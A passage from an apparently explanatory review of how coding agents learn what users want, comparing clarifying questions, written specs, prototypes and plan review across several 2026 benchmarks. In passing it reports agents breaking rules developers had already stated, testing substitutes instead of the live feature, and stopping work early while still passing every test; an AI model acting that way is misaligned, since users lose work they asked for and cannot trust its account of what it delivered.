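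A few of these conflicts clearly began with something unsaid. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to an agent's behaviour, using an earlier release of SWE-chat and more sessions from the same source as the study of 11,579. The agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the episodes, and in 44.10% of those, or about 12% of all episodes, the instruction had left out something important. In one, the developer asked for pagination and got endless scrolling instead of numbered pages. A question from the agent would probably have prevented this, but it would not have helped in the 38.33% of episodes where the agent broke a rule that the developer had already stated.

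For the benchmark *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations between clients and freelancers on the job platform Upwork, all from software jobs that paid at least $4,000. On average, 69.2% of the requirements missing from a client's first request came out in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. This fits the idea that clients know much of what they want and say it when someone talks to them. However, the timestamps don't show when coding began, so some clients may already have seen a first version. And if a conversation continued for months after delivery, its first quarter would cover most of the project.

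*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. In its benchmark, FeatureLoop, a simulated user adds requirements to each task in stages, with 147 groups of later requirements in total. The researchers judged that 85 of these groups, or 58%, depended on new information from the user or on a discovery that nobody could have made from the earlier conversation. Another 42 followed a direction that earlier requests had supported. In one task, a user can already create connected shapes in a drawing program and then asks for the connecting lines to follow when a shape moves.

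But Feng and colleagues built the sequence of requests themselves from public reports, so the 58% describes their tasks, not the habits of real users. "New information" also includes things a user knew from the start. To distinguish what users hadn't said from what they hadn't decided, researchers would have to ask them at each late request whether they could have made it on the first day.

### A disposable prototype before the spec

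Seyff and Glinz, whom Agarwal and colleagues quote, complain that spec-driven development "is largely silent on how the specification is produced". One possible way to produce it is to have the agent build a rough version, let the user try it, write the spec from what the user says, and delete the code. Software engineers call the rough version a throwaway prototype, as opposed to an evolutionary prototype, which developers improve until it becomes the product.

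Kwan and Berry describe a project in which this order worked well. A student, Lihua Ou, had 10 months to write a drawing program for Berry, who had received prototypes from earlier students. Ou planned to spend two months on requirements and four on implementation. Berry kept asking for revisions to the specification, which was written as a user's manual and took 4.9 months and 11 versions. Design and implementation then took only 2.4 months, and the project finished on time. Kwan and Berry warn that the requirements were unusually stable because Berry had used those prototypes. That stability is the appeal of prototyping first, although a single project with one developer can't show how often it works.

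Kwan and Berry also summarise two studies of software companies by MacCormack and colleagues. In the first, of 29 internet products, earlier market feedback was associated with higher quality, as judged by a panel of industry observers. In the second, of 29 projects, early prototypes were associated with higher productivity and fewer defects. Complete specifications were also associated with higher productivity, but not after the researchers controlled for other practices. Both studies relied on questionnaires, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to build prototypes early.

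Time pressure is a common reason to skip a prototype, but it may be a poor one. In *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer (2009) gave people little time to complete a design task. Those who could try several versions did better than those who could not. Newcomers who tried several versions did as well as people who had experience with the task but made only one attempt. The exercise was short, so it is little evidence about projects where a committee might take weeks to respond to a prototype.

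The benefit may not depend on having software to look at. Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that specifying and prototyping had both produced good software, and proposed that both might work because the team building the final product is thinking carefully about the problem for the second time. In a case from Kwan and Berry's survey that supports this, a group preparing a control system for a country's power plants ran out of money twice before coding could start, and used the delays to revise the requirements without building a prototype. The group's leader believed that the first version of the requirements would have led to a disastrous project, while the third led to a working system within budget, though almost six months late.

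For a coding agent's user, writing the throwaway code is now the smallest part of the work. In SWE-chat, sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code cost a median of $2.71 and took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines. At those rates, a 1,000-line prototype of the booking page would cost about $27 and take just under two hours. The rates come from very different projects and exclude the time people spend before and after a session. The secretary still has to find members to try the page, including some over 70, and then someone has to turn their reactions into a spec.

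Users may also be tempted to keep the prototype. In an automated scan of the committed code, Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote virtually everything, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code themselves. Such weaknesses hardly matter in a page with invented members that the volunteer deletes the same evening, but they would matter if the club put the page online with real phone numbers.

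A separate prototype makes most sense when the final version will take weeks and much depends on how the pages look or work. If an agent can build the whole booking page in an afternoon, the first version can serve as the prototype, and the club can keep the parts that are right. If the committee has already made a rule, such as the 24-hour deadline, asking the secretary about it takes a minute and is more reliable than waiting for someone to notice the wrong number on a screen.

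Some requirements only emerge from weeks of real use. Members can tell after five minutes whether the buttons are too small, but the committee would have to run the page for a month or two and look at the bookings to find out whether a 24-hour deadline leaves courts empty on Saturday mornings.

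## Can a written specification replace clarifying questions?

A written specification can replace clarifying questions if it already contains the answers. In the most direct comparison available, a coding agent delivered working software for 75% of tasks when given complete written requirements, and for 49% when it had to question a simulated client. But those requirements came from earlier conversations between real clients and freelancers. A user who starts with a one-line request has no such record, so someone still has to find out what the request leaves unspecified.

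### What a document does and what a conversation does

In a clarification, the agent asks the user about something the request leaves open. The answer reaches only that agent, in that session. A document also reaches colleagues and later agents, but its author has to predict what readers will misunderstand.

The tennis club's spec lets members cancel for free until 24 hours before the start. This seemingly exact rule becomes ambiguous if a member books a court from 10:00 to 12:00 on Saturday and, at 10:30 on Friday, cancels only the second hour. The notice is 23.5 hours if "the start" means 10:00, and 24.5 hours if it means 11:00. An agent would have to choose between these readings only if it stored both hours as one booking instead of two, and the secretary could hardly foresee that while writing the spec.

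In a conversation, the secretary only has to clear up what this agent has misunderstood. "Can members cancel part of a booking?" takes a few seconds to answer, and the question also shows the secretary how the agent pictures a booking. But the agent won't ask about something it wrongly believes it understands.

Specifications and clarifying questions are often used together. Spec Kit and Kiro can both have the agent question the user and put the answers into the spec, so developers who use these tools are choosing whether the agent asks questions before it drafts the spec.

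### Software built with and without questions

Li and colleagues compared the two directly in October 2026 with SWE-Clar, their benchmark of 100 tasks based on Upwork jobs. Each task runs as follows:

1. The agent receives an incomplete request and a folder of starter code and data.
2. It questions a simulated client, a language model that knows the complete requirements and answers only what the agent asks. Another model checks each reply before the agent sees it.
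3. When the agent decides that it knows enough, the questions end and it writes the software without further contact.
4. Acceptance tests check the result, and the task counts as delivered only if every test passes.

For two of the nine models tested, Li and colleagues also ran the tasks with no client contact and with the complete requirements in writing. These requirements did not include the tests or a sample solution.

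| Tasks delivered | No contact | After questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Without contact, the agents almost always guessed something wrong. Questions helped a great deal, and the document helped more. Even with the document, Luna failed a quarter of the tasks, so it also had trouble with the coding itself. Li and colleagues express the value of questions as a share of the gap between no contact and complete requirements. For Luna, the calculation is:

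```
gain from questions              49 - 6  = 43 points
gain from complete requirements  75 - 6  = 69 points
share of the gap closed          43 / 69 = 62.3%
```

For GLM-5.3 Flash, the share is 34/66, or 51.5%. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 tasks. Luna did 26 points better with complete requirements than with questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 37 points, so the document has a clear advantage, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

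The share of the gap that questions close also depends on the strict scoring. Each task has about five requirements, and missing one fails the task. When requirements are counted individually, Luna met 37.5% without user contact, 82.7% after asking questions and 93.2% with the complete document, so questions closed 81% of the gap. An agent that asks questions meets most requirements but often misses one, and some matter more than others.

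### Why questions fell short of the document

The main reason was probably that the agents stopped asking too soon. They could ask unlimited questions, but when they stopped, the client had fully disclosed only 33.6–53.7% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. This range understates what the agents knew, because it excludes partly disclosed requirements and anything they could work out from the starter files.

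Agents lost a little more information after the client had answered. Li and colleagues gave a second copy of each agent the same conversation and asked it to explain the requirements. For requirements the client had fully disclosed, 2.8–6.4% of the explanations were wrong and another 2.4–14.9% were incomplete.

Some agents explained a requirement correctly but wrote code that violated it. In one task, Luna explained that malformed data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give an empty result. But its program converted the malformed data into an empty list, so it returned an empty result instead of an error.

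The timing of the questions mattered too. Luna delivered 49% of tasks when it finished asking questions before it started to code, but 26% when it could alternate between the two. GLM-5.3 Flash fell from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused outdated assumptions with the client's newer answers. They did not test this, although the agents' explanations of the requirements were also worse at the end, which is consistent with it. Agents that could start coding at once may also have asked for less information.

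The simulated client was more reliable than most real ones. The checking model sent back the replies to 561 questions for revision, and 46.0% of those replies went from wrong to right. Nobody corrects a real client's answers this way. But a real client might volunteer something the agent hadn't asked about, which the simulated client avoided doing.

The complete requirements also had the benefit of hindsight, which few users have when they write a spec. GPT-6 Astra extracted them from the clients' first requests and their recorded conversations with freelancers, and two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks. Luna delivered 6% with the incomplete requests, which are closer to what clients write before anyone has questioned them.

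### When the user reveals requirements during the work

In SWE-Clar's main comparison, the client never sees the software. Real users often look at what the agent has built and then say what is wrong with it. In June 2026, *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues) measured how agents handle this. The study took 75 tasks with long, detailed instructions from three existing benchmarks and ran each in two ways. The agent either received the full instructions at once or worked with a simulated user who opened with a vague request and revealed the rest gradually. Both versions were graded with the same tests and scoring guides.

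The researchers modelled the user on the "expert nitpicker" from the SWE-chat logs. This user approves almost any reasonable plan, then reads the agent's code and raises one problem at a time. If the agent asks several unrelated questions at once, the user answers one or replies "one thing at a time". The user can search and read the code but can't run it.

In one task, the user asked for a way to carry several data streams over one network connection. In later messages, the user corrected the function that starts a session, the settings, the traffic counters and the function that opens a stream, in that order, and then asked for a missing identifier. Sessions averaged about seven user messages.

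| Tasks solved | Everything at once | Revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

Opus 4.8 solved about half as many tasks while taking 3.2 times as many steps, and its cost per task rose from $5.09 to $11.80. The left-hand column comes from a single run of each task, so Sonnet's small drop could easily be chance. The drops for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are too large to dismiss as chance.

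The agents mostly found out what the user wanted. By the end, the code from Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, according to a model that scored each version. Kimi K2.6 was an exception because in most sessions it submitted its work after the user's first correction, before hearing the remaining requirements. Code that addressed most of the goals could still fail, because one fault could fail the whole task, as in SWE-Clar.

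Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of failure in 287 unsuccessful sessions. About a third of the labels were for technical bugs, and another third were for forgotten requirements, which the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented. For example, in a task on the messaging library Kombu, the user wanted the software to notify a program when it lost its place as the active reader of a queue. The user also asked for a way to promote a different reader by hand. The agent built the manual promotion, but it demoted the old reader without notifying it.

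About 12% of the labels marked requirements that the simulated user had never revealed. In one task, the tests called a function without a list of allowed websites and expected it to use a built-in list, which the user had never mentioned. No agent could be expected to guess such a requirement, so the benchmark somewhat exaggerates how badly agents handle conversations that reveal requirements gradually.

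### When requests arrive in stages

Feng and colleagues got the opposite result in October 2026 with FeatureLoop. They ran 12 models on 61 tasks from 34 repositories, all with Claude Code as the harness. The starting code, the final requirements and the tests stayed the same in three conditions:

- **Everything upfront:** the agent receives the complete specification and has one session to implement it.
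- **Staged requests:** the agent receives the first request, responds, and then receives the next, over two to eight stages. It gets one response for each new request.
- **Staged requests with corrections:** the simulated user also reports failures, and the agent gets up to two more responses at each stage.

| | Everything upfront | Staged requests | Staged requests with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
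| Average success, 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (highest) | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Hy3 (lowest) | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| Average tokens per run | 6.9 million | 12.1 million | 17.8 million |

Staging the requests added 11.3 points (95% interval 6.1 to 18.6), and corrections added another 12.4 (8.3 to 17.1). All 12 models improved at both steps.

A correction describes up to two problems as a user would see them, such as a command that returns the wrong result. A language model writes it from the failed tests without revealing the tests. Of 733 stages that failed after the first response, agents fully repaired 113 (15.4%) after a correction. A fault that stays in the code also causes failures at every later stage, so one run can account for several of the failed stages.

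The higher success rate still seems to come from the runs that received corrections. In the third condition, 369 of the 732 runs succeeded without a failure report. That is 50.4%, almost the same as the success rate with staged requests alone. The other 100 successes came from runs with at least one failure report.

Individual pairs of runs are harder to interpret. In 119 cases, a model failed a task when corrections were unavailable and solved it when they were available. In 57 of those cases the model never received a correction, so ordinary variation between runs probably explains the different results.

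### Why the two results point in opposite directions

Gradually revealing requirements halved the best models' success in SWE-Interact but raised success in FeatureLoop. The choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference. The benchmarks tested different models, but all five in SWE-Interact did worse and all 12 in FeatureLoop did better. The conversations in the two benchmarks differ in several ways, and the researchers tested only some of them.

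| | SWE-Interact | FeatureLoop | Status as an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clearly the user reveals requirements | Vague opening, then casual corrections, with some details never mentioned | A prepared request for each stage | Partly tested: a more forthcoming user helped a little |
| Whether the user reports failures | The user reads the code but can't run it | Failed tests lead to reports, in the third condition only | Tested, but only together with extra attempts |
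| Number of attempts | One session, with revisions until the agent submits | One response per stage, then up to two more | Conjecture: nobody varied this alone |
| What agents forget or break | Forgotten requirements make up a third of failure labels | 11.4% of working requirements later fail | Counted, but not tested as a cause |

Raghavendra and colleagues repeated their experiment with a plainer user, who gave the requirements when the agent asked. In the data streams task, this user gave a long specification in the first message and approved the work after one small note. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of tasks with the plain user and 22.7% in the matching runs with the nitpicker. It solved 50.7% with the full instructions, so the slow release of details accounts for only a small part of the drop.

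The cause of the rest is unclear. The simulated user may lose exact names and formats that the tests require when it rewords the instructions, but nobody has measured how many failures this causes. FeatureLoop largely avoids this problem because reviewers checked the requests and tests at each stage. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with the plain user (25.3%) than with the full instructions (21.3%), but the difference is only three tasks.

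**Reports of failure.** Failure reports in FeatureLoop often gave agents information they had not found themselves. In 75.3% of the runs that still failed in the third condition, the agent had not tested the feature the way a user would reach it, or had tested a substitute. For example, an agent might test an internal function while the live program still used the old code. The user in SWE-Interact had to spot such faults by reading. FeatureLoop's corrections always came with another attempt, so the experiment can't separate the value of the information from that of the extra attempt.

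Staged requests also gave the agent more turns, and it used 75% more tokens than when it received everything upfront. No condition gave an agent the complete specification and then had it work through one section at a time. If staging helps because it divides the work, a developer with a finished spec could get the same benefit by handing it over in parts, as spec-driven tools do with their task lists. Using more tokens can't fully explain the benefit of staging, because Opus 4.8 used twice as many tokens in SWE-Interact's conversations and did worse.

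The kind of change may also matter, though this too is a conjecture. Later requests in FeatureLoop usually add to the software, while later messages in SWE-Interact often overturn a choice the agent had to guess, such as a function name, so the agent has to rewrite finished code.

**Forgetting.** The two counts of forgotten or broken requirements are not comparable, since one is a share of failure labels and the other is a share of requirements that had once worked. Agents in FeatureLoop also lost earlier work. In one run, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage of a chat program, then introduced an error that broke the program, and spent the remaining stages adding features to it anyway. Neither team counted how often agents overlook a line in a long specification, and without that count they can't attribute the forgetting to the conversation.

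A spec file might help an agent remember requirements. The agent could add each new requirement as the user states it, then check its work against the whole list before submitting. Li and colleagues recommend updating such a record when a client's answer changes an assumption, but none of the three teams tested this approach.

### Do agents notice that they should ask?

SWE-Clar told its agents to clarify anything important, so it measures how well they ask when instructed to. Agents rarely ask without such an instruction. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites an earlier release of SWE-chat in which agents sought clarification only 1–2% of the time.

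Vijayvargiya and colleagues built the benchmark Ambig-SWE by removing information from reports in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems. The agent still starts with a written description, but it can question a simulated user to get the missing information.

King and Flanigan replaced the description with a short opening message, so the agent had to learn almost everything by asking. They compared the standard version of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with the version from Ambig-SWE that is designed to ask about ambiguities. Both had the same tools, including one for messaging the user.

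The standard agent could ask for information at any time but rarely did, and it solved 32.9% of the problems, averaged over four models. The version designed to ask solved 44.1%. With GPT-5 mini, the success rate rose from 34.3% to 54.2%.

Models that were good at coding were not necessarily good at asking questions. In the version designed to ask questions, the larger GPT-5 solved 54.6% of the problems, hardly more than GPT-5 mini. King and Flanigan found that GPT-5 sometimes asked many unnecessary questions or failed to follow up on a missing detail. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

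*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on shorter problems. Its test set has 419 programming tasks with known gaps and 80 with none, and the agent may ask up to five questions on each. When simply prompted to ask or to write code, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the needed questions, though 59% of the questions it did ask were needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the four models, asking 32% of the needed questions.

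Running the model in a full coding harness does not necessarily fix this. Fang and colleagues ran Claude Code and OpenHands with the model Qwen3.8-27B, and both scored about 10% on F1, a measure that combines the two shares and is low when either is low. The tasks were small and the models used low reasoning effort, so an agent that reads a whole repository and thinks for longer might notice more.

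Most written specs have gaps, so an agent that overlooks gaps is a problem there too. The secretary may catch a wrong assumption about guests when approving the plan, but otherwise no one will notice it until a member tries to book a court for a visitor.

### All three benchmarks fix the goal in advance

In SWE-Clar, SWE-Interact and FeatureLoop, the researchers decided what the right answer was before the agent started. SWE-Clar's client answers the agent's questions from a fixed, private list of requirements. SWE-Interact's user follows the original task's instructions and lets the agent decide anything the instructions don't cover. FeatureLoop uses one prepared sequence of requests for each task and skips only those the agent has already satisfied. All three therefore measure how well a settled goal gets from the user to the agent, not how the user forms that goal.

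This limit favours the written specification. These experiments could start with a complete specification because someone had already made every decision. Real users discover some requirements only when they see or use the software, so even a careful writer could not include them in the first version. SWE-Clar also excluded design work that is hard to judge objectively, although users are especially likely to need something to look at in that kind of work.

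Because of the same limit, studies with simulated users miss part of what a conversation can do. A question can prompt a real user to make a decision, perhaps a hasty one, but a simulated user with a fixed list has no decisions left to make. To capture this effect, researchers would need users with a real stake in the software, and would have to record what those users wanted before the conversation, after it, and again after some weeks of use.

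Until someone runs such an experiment, the results apply best to requirements like the club's 24-hour rule, which the committee has already settled and only needs to pass on. They are a poor guide to questions nobody has decided yet, such as whether members should see who booked each court.

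## Does reviewing an agent's plan catch a misunderstood goal?

Reviewing a plan can catch a misunderstood goal if the plan reveals the misunderstanding and a reader who knows the goal notices it. Many developers only skim plans. When developers do correct a plan's description of what the software should do, agents usually carry out the correction. In the one study that checked the finished code for such corrections, agents seem to have missed only one of 22.

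Plans matter most when an agent misunderstands the goal and doesn't ask about it, because the user may still see the mistake in the plan.

### How plan mode works

In Claude Code, as Anthropic's *permission modes* describes it, a task in plan mode goes through four steps:

1. **Explore.** The user presses Shift+Tab or types `/plan` before a request. The agent reads files and runs commands to learn about the code, but doesn't edit it.
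2. **Draft.** The agent writes a plan.
3. **Wait.** The harness shows the plan to the user, who can approve it, say what to change or rewrite it in a text editor.
4. **Execute.** After approval, the agent starts editing.

Other coding agents have similar modes. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning for unclear requirements and major restructuring, and skipping it for renames and obvious bug fixes. xAI's agent can also enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous, but this helps only if the agent notices the ambiguity.

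Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, examined how plan mode was implemented and found that it was mostly a short prompt. The plan was an ordinary text file in its own folder. When plan mode began, the harness sent the model instructions to edit only that file. The model was also instructed to study the request and the code, design an approach, check it against the user's intentions and write the final plan, asking questions along the way. When the model signalled that it had finished, the harness read the file from disk and showed the approval screen. The editing tools remained available throughout, so only the instructions kept the model from using them on other files.

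Claude Code is now stricter and, according to its current documentation, blocks edits until the user approves the plan, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. Ronacher complained that the plan was hidden away, but users can now open it with a keyboard shortcut.

The way a user approves the plan affects whether the agent asks questions later. The first option on the approval screen normally starts auto mode, in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. In this mode, Claude Code also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Another setting lets the user clear the planning conversation on approval. If the secretary had mentioned guests in that conversation, the agent would lose that detail unless it had included it in the plan.

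### What a review could save

Suppose the tennis club's secretary asks for the booking page in plan mode and gets this plan:

```
1. Create a bookings table with member, court, start and end.
2. Show the free courts for the next 14 days.
3. Let members cancel free of charge until the booking starts.
4. Test booking, double booking and cancelling.
```

The committee wants 24 hours' notice. If the secretary spots the mistake in step 3, they can correct it in a few words. If nobody spots it until the page is live, the agent has to change the code, the page and the tests, and the club may already have had empty courts on Saturday mornings.

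For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners about how they use agents' plans. Some described similar problems. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Another had worked without plans early on and ended up with "a huge changeset that I cannot review".

For a review to prevent such a mistake, four things have to go right:

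- the plan shows the wrong assumption;
- the user reads that part of the plan;
- the user recognises the mistake;
- the agent follows the corrected plan.

If each of these four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, review would fix only 41% of wrong assumptions (0.8⁴). The 80% is invented, but it illustrates how a review that works fairly well at every step can still leave most mistakes unfixed.

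### Does the plan show the assumption?

The club's plan states when members can cancel, but its assumption about guests is much harder to see. To catch it, the secretary would have to notice that the bookings table has a place for a member but none for a guest, and that no step mentions guests.

An agent also can't write down a constraint it doesn't know about. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that couldn't be carried out because of a network restriction. Another team had documented the restriction deep in its wiki, and the agent had overlooked it. A second practitioner said some constraints existed only "in someone's head".

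Plan mode's instructions can also hide assumptions. In the version Ronacher examined, the prompt told the model to include only its recommended approach, not the alternatives. A secretary who reads "until the booking starts" doesn't learn that the agent chose this over requiring a day's notice, so she has less reason to question it.

The few plans that developers publish also focus on how to do the work. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* found that the 85 plan files it studied, from 10 repositories, mostly list implementation steps, files to change and tests. The researchers labelled each plan by its main purpose, and none was mainly about clarifying requirements. The plans average 876 words, long enough that a reviewer could overlook an assumption about the goal among the implementation details.

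These files provide little evidence of how people review plans. Most appear in only one commit, so they don't show any corrections the developer made before committing. One developer contributed 67 of the 85 files, and that person's habits may be unusual.

### Do people read the plan?

Six of the 10 practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed said they skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result. One read at most a page. Another said repeated confirmation requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

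Skimming a plan is less risky for someone who checks the work later. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. The club's secretary can't review the code that way, so a mistake missed in the plan will probably stay hidden until someone uses the page.

Developers often read specs selectively as well. Of the 13 tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, six read specs only in part, four left the review mainly to other agents, and three read them in full. Among tool makers, four of the six whose habits the researchers could classify read every spec in full. People who read every spec in full typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed specs together, so the difference between tool users and tool makers may come partly from the workplace.

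Agarwal and colleagues argue that reading only part of a plan can be reasonable, because the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria express what the user wants, while much of the rest is there for the agent. Leaving the whole review to another agent is riskier because no person decides what the software should do. A second agent could point out that the club's plan omits guests, but it couldn't know whether the club allows them.

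Public repositories show little sign of people reviewing each other's specs. In the sample of 266 repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 comments attached to lines of a spec, and 210 repositories had no such comments. Colleagues may have discussed the specs elsewhere, and authors may have reviewed their own specs without leaving comments.

A high approval rate doesn't show that engineers read plans carefully. HULA, a system described in 2025, required engineers to approve a plan of the changes to each file before it wrote any code. Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated in deployment. The plans may have been good, or the engineers may have approved them too readily.

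In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without close review. This finding concerns individual actions, so it is only indirect evidence about how carefully developers review plans.

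### Can the reader recognise the mistake?

The practitioners in the *WAYPOINT* interviews often checked whether the agent had understood their request rather than whether its proposal would work. That is the right check for a misunderstood goal, and a person who knows the goal can make it without knowing the code, provided the plan describes what the software will do. The secretary would understand the step about cancelling, but might not realise that a database table with no place to record a guest rules guests out.

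*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a person in the secretary's position. She had no formal software training and used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. She approved or revised each proposed approach before the agent wrote code, then tried the result on a private test site.

Trying the site worked well for behaviour she could see, but the clearest failures were in parts she couldn't inspect. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that there was a usable backup. This is a single case, but a plan would have the same weakness, because "back up the data every night" looks equally good whether or not anyone will be able to restore the data.

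Reading a plausible plan may even make people less critical. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), people edited an agent's plans for everyday tasks such as arranging a trip. Felder and colleagues cite the study as finding that reviewing a plausible plan before execution can increase misplaced trust. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and the tasks did not involve code. Current agents make fewer mistakes but also write more convincing plans, so it is unclear whether the problem has shrunk.

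A plan is also a poor way to discover requirements that people recognise only once the app is on screen, such as whether members should see who booked each court.

### A plan designed for review

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, to make plans easier to question. It instructs the agent to list its assumptions and say what supports each one: evidence in the repository, a named outside source, a check planned for later, or nothing. After drafting the plan, the agent rereads it to find assumptions it used but did not state. The plan also shows important decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected, and folds away details that only the agent needs. For the tennis club, one entry might read:

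```
Assumption: only members play on the courts.
Evidence: none.
If this is wrong: bookings need a guest's name and perhaps a fee.
```

Waypoint shows the user the plan's assumptions, so the user doesn't have to notice unaided what the plan leaves out. The user can reject an assumption, comment on any passage, edit the text or add acceptance criteria, and then send the plan back for revision. The user doesn't have to confirm each assumption, because the researchers feared that repeated confirmations would encourage users to approve automatically.

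To test Waypoint, researchers had 16 developers each plan two features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One feature let users restore deleted bookmarks, and the other let them arrange lists by hand. Each developer planned one feature in Waypoint and the other in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The researchers then sorted everything the developers asked for or commented on.

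| What the developer's comment was about | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| What the software must do | 7 | 15 |
| How to implement it | 7 | 6 |
| A question about the plan | 11 | 17 |
| More detail on something in the plan | 3 | 8 |
| The plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Directing the agent or the session | 8 | 2 |
| Approval of a particular part | 0 | 8 |
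| Total | 54 | 83 |

With Waypoint, developers made 35 comments about behaviour or verification, compared with 13 in ordinary plan mode. Review and revision also took longer, averaging 18.0 minutes compared with 8.2, including the time the agent took to revise the plan. All but two requests led to a change or a clarification, and both exceptions were in ordinary plan mode.

Developers still read selectively even in a study where reviewing the plan was the whole task. In seven of the 32 sessions, the developer accepted the plan without making any of the kinds of comments listed in the table.

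Developers felt more confident with Waypoint than with ordinary plan mode. On a five-point scale, they rated their ability to judge the plan's assumptions at 3.81 versus 3.13, and their willingness to let the agent carry out the plan at 3.88 versus 3.38. But they did not score significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan. The quiz had only three questions, so it could easily have missed an improvement. The result also fits the concern that a well-presented plan raises trust more than understanding.

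The experiment can't show what share of misunderstandings a review catches, because the researchers chose features with clear written requirements and did not plant mistakes in the plans. The 22 comments about required behaviour include new wishes as well as corrections. One developer, for example, wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, a choice much like the club's 24 hours. Waypoint also changed the plan's content, the screen and the coding instructions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped most.

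### Does the agent follow the approved plan?

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that some developers check the plan instead of the code because it takes less work. These developers assume the agent will follow the plan. One practitioner in the *WAYPOINT* interviews barely reviewed finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown". A developer who works this way won't notice when the agent departs from the plan.

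Felder and colleagues tested this assumption by having agents implement all 32 accepted plans without human help. They then traced 51 of the developers' requests from the plans into the finished work. The agents had followed 42 of them.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Requests followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Implementations that passed type checking, an automatic check for some coding errors | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
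| Average number of test cases added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Average implementation time | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average implementation cost | $3.29 | $4.15 |

The first row doesn't allow a fair comparison of the tools, because developers asked for different things in each. The requests the agents missed are more informative. Six of the nine concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages, and two concerned the structure of the code. Only one seems to have been about what the software should do. In that case, the agent built the server's part of a restore function but left out the controls for users. The agents implemented the other 21 requests about behaviour. If that pattern holds more widely, a secretary who corrects the cancellation rule in a plan can expect the agent to build the corrected rule.

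All 32 implementations passed every test the researchers had written for the features, as did 16 more that agents produced without a plan. This suggests that the written requirements were clear enough on their own. But the tests did not cover the user interface. In one case, the agent stopped after the server code and never made the planned changes to the web and mobile apps, yet its work passed every test.

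The plans that Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied were a general routine for fixing bugs, which no user had reviewed. The routine told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and validate the fix. The researchers analysed 21,120 runs with four models, up from 16,991 in an earlier version of the study. They scored how closely each run followed the routine:

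```
compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

Coverage is the share of planned steps that the agent took, and order is the share it took in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of work that the plan didn't include. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and stops has taken two of the four steps in the right order, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or 0.63.

Agents often departed from the routine, most commonly by skipping the attempt to reproduce the bug, but all four models still fixed fewer bugs when they weren't given the routine. Agents given the routine with one step removed generally did worse than agents given no plan. Part of this loss came from DeepSeek-R1, which often began writing its commands in a format the harness couldn't use.

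These results measure whether an agent followed the planned steps, so an agent that completed all four but built the wrong cancellation rule would score a perfect 1. Some departures from the plan were sensible, as when GPT-5 mini skipped reproducing easy bugs. The models tested are weaker than today's best, which may follow plans more closely.

Repeating the plan to the agent could still help users on long tasks. Liu and colleagues suspected that a plan loses influence as the context fills with code and error messages. When they repeated it every five steps, agents fixed more bugs. The secretary could similarly ask the agent to reread the approved plan before it finishes. The secretary can also run a simple test without reading any code, by booking a court for this evening and seeing whether cancelling it costs the court fee.

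## Can tests and acceptance criteria carry a goal better than prose?

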